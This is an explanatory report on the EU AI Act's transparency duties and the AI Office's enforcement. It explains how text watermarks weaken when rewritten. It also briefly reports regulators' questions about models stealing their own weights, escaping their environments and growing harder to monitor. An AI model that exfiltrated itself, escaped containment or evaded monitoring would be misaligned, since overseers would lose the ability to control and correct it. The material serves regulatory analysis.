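The main guide to the article is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, thirteen days before the duties began. Like the Commission's other guidelines, they are not binding.

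### Chatbots and the obviousness exception

Article 50(1) applies to systems that hold a two-way exchange with people. It covers chatbots, phone assistants, companion robots and AI accounts on social media, but not spam filters, translation tools or ordinary out-of-office replies.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. In the European Commission's view, a provider cannot rely only on a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague name such as "assistant", or a remark that the system uses a large language model. Companion apps, and systems that deal with children or give financial advice, will probably need to repeat the notice. A system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is.

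The provider can leave out the notice if the use of AI would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This exception covers a coding assistant available only to professional developers and the characters in a single-player video game, but not a helpdesk chatbot or a lifelike robot pet. The European Commission would limit the exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left", and would not apply it to systems open to the general public if children, elderly people or people who know little about AI might be less sure.

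That is stricter than the article, which bases its test on a reasonably well-informed person. If the exception fails whenever some users are badly informed, little of that test remains. A provider could argue this in court, but adding a one-line notice takes so little effort that few are likely to do so. Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it unclear how the test will work outside the Commission's examples.

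The law enforcement exception lets police use an undercover chatbot to talk to suspects, if the law authorises this and protects other people's rights. It does not cover chatbots that the public uses to report crimes, so people using those must be told that they are talking to AI.

### An agent that answers customers' emails

If an online shop buys an AI agent that reads complaints and replies by email, the agent's provider must build in a disclosure, such as a label at the top of each message. The shop has no duty under Article 50(1) unless it is also the provider, for example because it built the agent itself.

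Whether customers must be told depends on what the shop's employees do:

| How the shop replies | Notice required? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes and sends the email | Yes | The customer is dealing directly with AI |
| The agent drafts it, and an employee checks it properly and sends it | No | The customer is dealing with the employee |
| The agent drafts hundreds, and an employee approves them all unread | Yes | The mere possibility of human review is not enough |
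| A fixed rule sends everyone the same acknowledgement | No | The rule is not an AI system |

In the first three cases, the provider may also have to mark the text under Article 50(2), which has no exception for human review. An email that an employee has reviewed and approved can therefore reach the customer with a hidden mark but no visible notice.

The disclosure duty is harder to apply to agents that contact strangers. If a user asks an agent to book a table, its provider can't know in advance whether it will fill in a web form or phone the restaurant. The European Commission wants such an agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever it is reasonably likely to interact with a person.

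The guidelines also say that an agent must disclose who it is acting for. This is useful for the restaurant, but Article 50(1) only requires that people know they are dealing with AI. An authority might therefore struggle to punish a provider whose agent discloses that it is AI but does not name its client.

### What needs a machine-readable mark

Article 50(2) requires providers of AI systems that generate or alter audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. People outside the company must be able to check the mark.

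Providers do not have to mark AI-generated source code, single words, playlists of existing songs, or messages that only machines will read. Strictly technical documents are also exempt if they stay within a defined group of professionals. Ropes & Gray warns that a document loses this exemption if it later ends up in a marketing presentation, and that a plain-language guide to software is not exempt just because the code is.

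The most important exception is for systems that help with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user put in. The European Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Rewriting a text so that its style, structure and meaning change |
| Translating a text | Summarising a text |
| Turning a black-and-white photo into a colour one | Changing a person's skin colour |
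| Blurring a face | Replacing a face |
| Removing noise from a recording | Generating realistic speech in a particular person's voice |

The exemption depends on whether the AI changes the meaning, not on how much work it does. Translations are exempt even though they replace every word, but summaries are not, even when they mostly reuse the author's phrases. The exemption for colouring old photos is generous, since the software has to guess the colours.

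### How marks work

**Signed metadata** is a record attached to a file that marks the content as AI-generated or AI-altered. The provider signs the record with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether someone has tampered with it. A valid signature is strong evidence, but the record is easy to lose. For example, a screenshot of a marked image does not include it.

A **watermark** is a pattern in the content itself, such as tiny changes to the pixels of an image that people can't see but software can detect. A well-made watermark survives a screenshot. In text, a watermark has to be a pattern in the choice of words.

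**Fingerprints and logs** stay with the provider. A fingerprint is a compact description of an image or recording that the provider can compare with a file submitted later. A log is a stored copy of the output, usually text. Nobody can strip them from the content because they aren't part of it, but the provider has to keep records of what its users generated.

Software can also check unmarked content for traces that AI tends to leave. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) treats this "forensic" detection as too immature to meet the Act's requirements on its own.

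### What the code asks of providers

Like the separate code for general-purpose models, this code is voluntary, with similar consequences for companies that don't sign. Six independent experts led the drafting and published the final version on 10 June 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that companies can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance.

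The code's starting point is that no single technique is good enough for most content that can spread online. The number of marks depends on the type of content:

| Content | Marks required by the code |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and a watermark |
| Loose text of more than 200 tokens, such as a chatbot's answer | A watermark |
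| Loose text of fewer than 200 tokens | None |

Two hundred tokens is roughly 150 English words, so many of the shop's emails would need no mark.

The code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that only C2PA meets the code's description. C2PA is an industry standard for recording where content came from.

Signatories must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests if the tool is expensive to run. Media, researchers, schools and authorities always have free access.

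Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, because separate tools are of limited use to someone who finds a suspicious image and doesn't know which system made it. They could, for example, build a shared detector or add a readable "signpost" to the content that shows which detector to use. Freshfields notes that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video, which the final code lists only as one of several options. The first draft also required fingerprints or logs "where necessary", but the final code makes them optional.

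For loose text, signatories can restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists and researchers, because the results may be misleading. The restriction is understandable, since a false result could get a student accused of cheating. But it fits badly with the European Commission's reading of Article 50(2), which says that people exposed to content must have the means to check it. An ordinary reader who suspects that AI wrote a long online review may have no way to find out.

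### Why text marks are fragile

A simple text watermark shows why length matters. The provider secretly divides all tokens into two equal groups, "green" and "red", and makes the model slightly prefer green ones. Human writing should contain about half of each. The detector counts the green tokens and calculates how far the result is from chance:

**z = 2 × (share of green tokens − 0.5) × √(number of tokens)**

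A higher z means the text is less likely to contain so many green tokens by chance. Suppose the model picks green tokens 65% of the time.

| Text | Share of green tokens | z | How often unmarked text would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 65% | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 65% | 2.1 | About 1 in 60 |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten | 57.5% | 2.1 | About 1 in 60 |
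| 800 tokens, half of them rewritten | 57.5% | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |

Rewriting half of the text halves the signal, so the detector needs four times as much text for the same confidence. A detector that flagged everything with a z-score of 2.1 or higher would wrongly flag about 17,000 of every million human-written texts. These figures are illustrative, and real watermarks are more sophisticated but have the same problem. The provider could strengthen the signal by making the model use green tokens more often, but this would worsen its word choices.

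### What "effective" and "robust" require

Under Article 50(2), marking and detection must work well, withstand changes to the content, give reliable results and be compatible with other systems, but only as far as the technology allows. The type of content, the cost and the state of the art all count in judging this.

Under the code, a solution is **effective** if people can access the detection results and understand them. There is no numerical measure for this. **Reliability** is about how accurately the tool recognises unaltered content, and **robustness** is about how well it copes once someone has changed the content. Bontcheva and colleagues list what robustness tests should include:

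- ordinary changes, such as compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing and translation
- leaving the digital world and coming back, for example when someone prints and scans an image or films a screen
- deliberate attacks, including removing a mark or copying one onto other content.

Copying matters because someone could put an AI mark on a genuine photograph to discredit it.

Neither the code nor the guidelines reports how often existing marks survive such treatment or sets a passing score. Until recognised benchmarks emerge, signatories test their systems with their own benchmarks. They must give authorities their compliance documents and access to their marking and detection tools on a reasoned request, but the code does not require them to publish the test results. An outsider therefore can't tell how often a signatory's watermark survives a screenshot, except by testing it.

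This makes "robust" a relative standard. If a skilled attacker removes a watermark and no available technique would have resisted the attack, the provider has not necessarily broken the law. A provider of an image generator that relies only on metadata is in a much weaker position, because a screenshot removes the metadata and watermarks are available. A small company can't use a lack of staff as an excuse, because the European Commission regards technical feasibility as independent of a provider's resources, although the cost of a solution can count.

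Readers can learn more from a mark than from its absence. An unmarked image may be genuine, but it may also come from an old system, a provider that ignores the law or a user who removed the mark.

### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

Under Article 50(3), deployers must tell people when they are exposed to a system that uses biometric data to infer their emotions or intentions, or to sort them into categories such as age or gender. The Act bans some of these systems, including most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

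A museum that uses cameras to estimate visitors' ages could put a notice at every entrance to the room. A company whose software detects anger in callers' voices should tell them at the start of the call. Under the AI Act, both must disclose that the system is operating but don't have to explain why. Data protection law may require them to give the reasons.

The duty to inform people also applies when the deployer analyses recordings later. A shop that films its customers on Monday and estimates their moods on Friday should have put up a sign by Monday, because people must be informed when they are first exposed. The definition of biometric categorisation excludes functions that are a strictly necessary part of another commercial service.

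The police exception in Article 50(3) is slightly wider than the exceptions to the other three duties. It applies if the rules on police powers permit the use, with safeguards, while the others require a law that authorises the use.

### Which images are deepfakes

Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, sound recording or video that AI has generated or altered. It must resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event, and someone must be likely to mistake it for authentic or truthful content. Content can meet this definition even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone.

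The European Commission interprets "existing" in the definition of a deepfake to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic portrait of an invented woman is therefore a deepfake if an advertiser presents her as a satisfied customer, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. This interpretation serves the rule's purpose, since an invented customer can mislead people as much as a real one. But it is hard to reconcile with the word "existing", and an advertiser could reasonably challenge it.

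Product pictures can also be deepfakes. An advertiser may show a real car in front of an AI-generated mountain without labelling the picture, as long as the picture does not mislead anyone about the car. If AI makes the car itself look better than it is, the advertiser must label the picture, and the rules on misleading advertising still apply.

The duty to label deepfakes does not apply to private individuals. Someone who makes a fake video of a politician for fun and posts it on social media does not have to label it, even if millions of people see it. Hosting the video does not by itself make the platform a deployer. In such cases, Article 50 requires only the provider's machine-readable mark, so if that mark is lost, the video may carry no sign that it is AI-generated. People who regularly earn money from their videos count as professionals and must label their deepfakes.

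### A retouched news photograph

If a newspaper uses AI software to edit a photo of a minister at a demonstration, the software's provider is responsible for the mark and the newspaper is responsible for the label.

| Edit | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Brightening the photo slightly | No | No |
| Blurring a child's face | No | No |
| Removing an irrelevant passer-by at the edge | Probably not | Probably not |
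| Removing the police officers behind the minister | Yes | Yes |
| Adding protesters to make the crowd look larger | Yes | Yes |

The third and fourth edits may take the same tool and the same few seconds, but they differ because the police officers are part of the story. The European Commission gives removing a passer-by as an example of a change that may be insignificant, but it is stricter about edits to journalistic images that go beyond normal editorial practice. A cautious newspaper would not remove people from news photos.

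An editor's approval does not remove the need for a label. The exception for human review and editorial responsibility applies only to text.

Under the code, deployers should use a label with the letters "AI". They can use a free EU icon, with the optional word "generated" or "modified". Bontcheva and colleagues report that, in user tests in several member states, designs with a word such as "modified" did significantly better on noticeability and clarity than other designs. They give no sample size or scores. For a deepfake video, the label should appear at the beginning, after interruptions and, where possible, at regular intervals. An audio deepfake should normally start with a short spoken notice.

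### A satirical video

If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that does not spoil the work. For example, a comedy programme with a deepfake of a finance minister singing can disclose the use of AI in the credits or beside the video, and does not need a label over the image. The same applies to a film that uses AI to make an actor look younger.

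The programme can't use the lighter rule if the joke is unclear. Suppose the video shows the minister at a normal lectern, soberly announcing a tax on bicycles. Some viewers will believe it, so it needs an ordinary label even though its makers meant it as satire. This will annoy satirists whose jokes depend on briefly fooling the audience. The European Commission also says that the ordinary rule applies if a deepfake both informs and entertains.

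A label in the credits can be lost when a viewer posts a twenty-second clip. The programme's makers have to consider the audience they can reasonably foresee, but not every later copy, and the viewer has no duty to label a purely personal post. A small label inside the picture would be more likely to survive, though the Act does not require one.

### An article drafted by AI

The second part of Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or manipulated text that someone publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. These matters include politics, health, the environment, consumer safety and business news that merits public debate. The duty extends beyond the press to texts such as a listed company's report for investors or a weather service's storm warning. It does not cover a fantasy novel or a chatbot's private answer to one user.

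The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Suppose a journalist asks AI to draft an article about a town council's budget, checks the figures against the council's documents, rewrites two paragraphs and sends it to an editor, who approves it. The newspaper does not have to label the article, because people have reviewed it and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This exception does not apply if the journalist only corrects the spelling, because the European Commission treats fact-checking as the minimum. It also does not apply if the newspaper's software substantially reworks the article after the editor has approved it. A new AI-generated summary at the top of the page needs its own review or a label.

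This exception makes sense because readers mainly need to know whether somebody takes responsibility for the facts, but it is difficult to enforce. Under the code, media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures, and other signatories need a written policy and a named person or body with editorial responsibility. They don't have to document the review of each article. An authority that suspects a website of publishing hundreds of unread AI articles a day can compare the site's output with the size of its staff, but will rarely be able to prove that nobody checked a particular article.

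The exception also does not affect the duty to mark. A detector might therefore find the AI provider's watermark in a properly edited article that a newspaper published without a label. That would not mean the newspaper had broken the law.

### The grace period that ended on 2 December

The Omnibus delayed only one duty in Article 50, the marking requirement in Article 50(2). Under Article 111(4), providers of generative systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have given them until 2 February 2027. Systems released on or after 2 August 2026 had no extra time.

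The grace period did not apply to the other three duties. An older chatbot that also generated images had to identify itself as AI from August, but its images could remain unmarked until December. The European Commission's web page about the code, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, is misleading on this point because it mentions the marking and labelling duties together and then says that older systems have until December. The guidelines correctly limit the extra time to marking.

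Content made before the duties began is treated differently depending on its type:

| Content | Duty |
|---|---|
| Any output generated before 2 August 2026 | No retroactive mark |
| Deepfake made before 2 August 2026 | No retroactive label |
| Public-interest text generated and published before 2 August 2026 | No label |
| Public-interest text generated before 2 August 2026 but published later | Label, unless the editorial exception applies |
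| Deepfake made on or after 2 August 2026, even with an older system | Label |

The European Commission encourages deployers to label old deepfakes anyway, but does not expect them to search their archives. The difference between text and deepfakes follows from Article 50(4), which refers to text that "is published" but to systems that generate or manipulate deepfakes. As a result, an advertiser could apparently make a deepfake in July 2026 and publish it unlabelled in October. Output that older systems produced during the grace period presumably needs no mark either, because the providers of those systems did not yet have to add one.

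As of 5 December, three days after the grace period ended, the code's list of signatories was the best public evidence of companies' intentions. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) counted 266 organisations, of which 103 had signed the section for providers, 219 the section for deployers, and 56 both. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Meta has also signed, though it refused to sign the separate code for general-purpose models. X and the image generator company Midjourney are not on the list.

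Companies that sign promise to mark content, but the list of signatories does not show whether their systems do so. Companies that have not signed may also comply by other means. A better test would be to generate images and text with the most popular systems, edit them in the ways the code describes, and check which marks the providers' detectors still find.

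## How the AI Office enforces the rules on models

Providers of general-purpose AI models had duties under Chapter V for a year before anyone could enforce them. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask a company for its documentation, but the company could refuse without risking a fine. Since then, the European Commission has been able to demand answers, test models, order changes and impose fines. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, wrote to an MEP in reply in June that requests for information would become mandatory from August, as would access to models where necessary.

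Under Article 88, only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, and it assigns that task to the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a model provider of breaking the rules can ask the Commission to act. The Office's powers over AI systems, as opposed to models, come from other articles.

### The powers in order

| Article | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance |
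| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
| 93(1)(a) | Order the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | The order is necessary and appropriate |
| 93(1)(b) | Order the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised serious, substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| 93(1)(c) | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
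| 93(3) | Make a provider's commitments binding | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers them |
| 101 | Impose a fine | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 93, the AI Office can request that a provider take measures, and a provider that ignores the request risks a fine. Before it requests information, access or measures, the AI Office can invite the provider to a "structured dialogue" about the problem and possible solutions.

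The Commission does not have to use every power in turn. If a provider published no training summary, the Commission could fine it without ever evaluating the model.

### Simple requests and decisions

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

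Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first requests were titled "Simple request for information". The term is familiar from EU competition law and the Digital Services Act. Under those laws, the Commission can fine a company for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for not answering.

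Article 91 does not contain this distinction, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. As the articles are worded, a provider that ignores a simple request risks a fine. The Commission seems to be gentler in practice. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company faces a fine if it still does not answer. Relying on a second request would be risky, because Article 91 does not guarantee one.

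### Access to the model

The Commission can evaluate a model under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedural rules for evaluations and fines. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply.

Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. It can demand at least as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do.

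Both rules make sense for safety tests. If a provider's public chatbot refuses to write malware, an evaluator who can use only the chatbot learns how well the filters work, but not what the model could do for someone who stole its parameters and removed the filters. If the provider could read the evaluators' prompts, it could train the next version to pass those particular tests.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. When it judges their independence, it must consider their contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months, but such contracts do not automatically exclude an expert. This requirement could complicate appointments, because relatively few people can test the most advanced models and the companies that build them already pay some of those people. The provider can object to an expert in writing, and the Commission can end the appointment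 if it finds that the expert is not independent or can't keep information confidential.

### Orders, recalls and commitments

Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, but does not mention the extra duties in Article 55. The Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious grounds for concern. It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first evaluating the model, but a fine does not specify which safeguards to add.

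The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no such precondition. A restriction might keep a model from the general public but leave it available to vetted security researchers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and a recall also affects existing customers. If the model runs on the provider's own servers, the provider can recall it by switching off access in the EU. A recall can do little about copies already downloaded.

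A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering safety commitments during a structured dialogue. If the Commission accepts the commitments, it issues a decision that makes them binding and declares that it has no further grounds to act. This is quicker for both sides than disputing what Article 55 requires, but it leaves that question unresolved for everyone else. The Commission can reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments or gave misleading information.

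The Scientific Panel of independent experts can prompt any of this by issuing a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk but has not been classified that way. An alert allows the Commission to use its powers to investigate but does not require it to. No alert had become public by early December 2026.

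### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine under Article 101 depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year:

**ceiling = 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher**

- For a provider with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, or 15% of turnover.
- For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% is €600 million, so that is the ceiling.

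The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum fine is a larger share of the company's turnover, but the fine the Commission sets must still be proportionate. The Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, including under the code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

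The same maximum fine applies to breaching a duty, misleading the Commission, refusing access to a model and ignoring an order. In theory, a provider could be fined as much for giving a false answer to a questionnaire as for failing to assess the risk of a cyberattack.

It is doubtful whether the Commission can fine a company for what it did before 2 August 2026. The duties already applied, but the Commission's power to fine under Article 101 did not, and EU law generally forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened before that power took effect. A fine would be easier to defend if it were based on what the companies did after it took effect, for example if they left a faulty risk assessment uncorrected.

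### From opening a case to a decision

The procedural regulation sets out the steps that lead to a fine. The Commission can request information or evaluate a model before it opens formal proceedings, so a provider may spend months answering questions before any case begins. If the Commission opens proceedings and finds a breach, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes.

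The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives these findings. It gets every document the findings mention, with business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can generally see the whole file unredacted if they agree not to show it to the provider.

The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. The five years restart each time it requests information, requests access to a model, invites the provider to a structured dialogue or opens proceedings. If a breach ended in March 2027 and the Commission requested information about it in March 2029, it would have until March 2034. Even with restarts, it must impose any fine within ten years, not counting time spent in court.

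The procedural regulation's most far-reaching provision lets the Commission order interim measures in urgent cases, before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of a breach (that a breach looks likely on first examination) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. But Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no express power to order interim measures, and the Commission cannot give itself new powers in a procedural regulation, so a provider could challenge such an order. The Commission would probably reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only adds a faster procedure.

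### The Office in August 2026

An official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38, about a quarter of the total, in AI safety. Virkkunen had said in June that the safety unit had over 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the regulation and safety units combined.

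The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for enforcement. Filling them all would expand the two units by about half, to 110 people. But the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, so they provided no extra staff in the first months of enforcement.

The Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts, advises the Office on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them, as the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) describes. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June for two-year terms. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, which includes the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

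Alessandro Abate, a University of Oxford computer scientist who specialises in verifying and controlling AI systems, joined the Office as lead scientific adviser. The European Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November, still includes Abate. The list may be out of date, but if Abate is still a member, working for the Office could conflict with the panel's role of giving it independent advice.

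The Office opened three reporting channels, which the European Commission promises to treat as confidential:

| Channel | Who can use it | Whom they can report |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint tool | Any person or organisation | Providers of AI systems that the Office supervises |
| Whistleblower tool | People who work with a provider | Providers of AI systems or models |
| Downstream channel | Companies that build AI systems on a model | The model's provider |

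None of these channels fits a novelist who believes that a model provider copied her books despite an opt-out. She doesn't work with the provider or build on its model, and the complaint tool covers AI systems, not model providers' duty to have a copyright policy. She can still write to the Office, but she lacks the formal right to complain that Article 89 gives downstream companies. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a downstream company's complaint, it must also hear that company before closing them.

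### The first requests

News reports give three dates for the AI Office's first requests for information, each referring to a different event. According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent the requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. On 26 August, Euractiv published an interview in which Virkkunen revealed that the Commission had used its new powers that week. The Commission confirmed the requests at its midday press briefing on 1 September, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026).

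The requests had two subjects. On **safety and security**, the Commission asked some providers of the most advanced models how they stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that not every provider received these questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

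On **copyright and training data**, the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had previously found that many providers published only sketchy summaries or none at all. Companies with only older models may have a valid reason for not having complied yet, because their deadline is August 2027.

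The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) attributes this to an interview with Virkkunen and adds that several Chinese companies, which it does not name, had also received binding requests. No other recipient is publicly confirmed.

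It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic were part of the August round. Inside IT presents them as two of the 30 or so companies the Commission had already contacted, but Stanciuc dates their requests to October. Constantin, citing a Euronews report, writes that both had voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents and that the Office sent its requests after finding those documents insufficient. The two companies may have received general questions in August and questions about the incidents later.

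### From questions to a possible case

The Commission's language became sharper in September. On the 11th, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control, on whether people can still monitor the newest models, and on AI that improves itself. In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Five days later, in Dublin, she said that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. She did not name any company in that speech.

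By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to a report summarised by Uuk, it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about later changes may prove the most useful, because the answers concern what the companies did after the power to fine began.

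Bloomberg reported on 4 December, as relayed by Stanciuc, that the Commission might open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Some news reports already call this an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense, but as of early December 2026 there were no known formal proceedings against a model provider, evaluations under Article 92, orders under Article 93, or fines. It is also still disputed whether Article 55 covers models in testing, as these were.

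### Does the Office lack the staff or the will?

Some critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Her figure is close to the size of the compliance team alone. It seems fairer to include the safety team, which would help to evaluate models, and this roughly doubles the figure.

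Even 72 people is not many, since they may have to read answers from more than 30 companies on copyright while checking the safety of the most advanced models. Judging whether the answers are true is harder than sending a questionnaire, and a company can afford many more engineers and lawyers than the Office. Evaluations would strain the Office more, though the Commission can hire outside experts for them and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides support. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic offered ENISA access to its Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández.

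Doubts about the Commission's willingness to enforce the rules partly concern how the United States would react. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of consequences. In their appeal to the Commission before enforcement began, researchers and civil society groups argued that the rules would be credible only if the Commission used penalties where appropriate. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, complained in July that Europe had said nothing about OpenAI's incident.

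The Commission can reasonably answer the charge of silence, because it had no power to compel or fine anyone that month. It sent its first requests 22 days after it gained those powers and has since put further questions to two of the world's leading AI companies, which suggests it has some will to enforce the rules. But Regnier exaggerated on 11 September by calling the Act "fully enforced". By then the Commission was known to have used only its mildest power over model providers, and legislators had postponed the high-risk rules.

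Four months is too short to conclude much from the absence of a fine. The Commission still has to assess the replies, and a rushed decision that the Court of Justice later annulled would weaken the rules more than a slow one. The open letter that Uuk summarises asks the Commission to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to fines and the removal of models from the market. OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious candidates for such measures, but their cases raise difficult questions about testing and conduct before August 2026.

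Missing training summaries would be an easier test of whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to enforce the rules. The Office can check a provider's website for a summary of any model released after August 2025, and it can prove a breach without access to the model, outside experts or a theory of systemic risk. If a provider still has no summary a year after the first letter, and the Commission has neither ordered it to publish one nor opened proceedings, a shortage of technical staff would not adequately explain the delay.

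## Who supervises AI systems, and the fines they can impose

Only the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but it shares supervision of AI systems with national market surveillance authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The national authorities are the default supervisors, the AI Office supervises two groups of systems defined in Article 75, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. Their powers to enforce the Act against AI systems began on 2 August 2026. Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, but most missed that deadline, and many were still not ready a year later.

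### What each country had to set up

Article 70 requires every member state to have at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority. Market surveillance authorities police AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can monitor systems remotely, obtain documentation, datasets and source code, demand corrections and impose penalties. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the outside bodies that certify high-risk systems. They have little to do until the high-risk rules apply, so a country can manage without one for now.

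A country with several market surveillance authorities must choose one as its single point of contact for the public and for other governments.

Governments can otherwise organise supervision as they like. Cyprus gave all three roles to its Commissioner of Communications. Finland divided market surveillance among existing regulators, including those for energy and medicines, and a Dutch draft law would use ten regulators. A medicines regulator knows far more about hospitals than a new AI agency would, but it may have nobody who can test a chatbot. When several regulators share the work, they can also interpret the same article differently.

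### How many countries were ready

A week before the August 2025 deadline, some member states had still not formally designated their authorities, as Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found. ECO's *Portugal is not alone* counted seven countries with a regulator that September. The most recent full count comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that runs a website about the Act, and dates from 17 June 2026:

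| Authorities named | Number | Member states |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds | 9 | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| Partly settled | 12 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither | 6 | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

The middle group includes countries that have only a draft law or an announcement. Spain, which has had a dedicated AI agency since 2023, is further along than most of them but still has no notifying authority.

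The Commission's list of contact points had eight entries in March 2026, three of them marked as awaiting a final national decision. Only five of those eight countries are also on the list of nine. The Commission included Latvia, Luxembourg and Spain, but left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which all had laws or decrees in place. Its list depends on what governments notify to it, so it probably lags behind national law in some cases and runs ahead of it in others.

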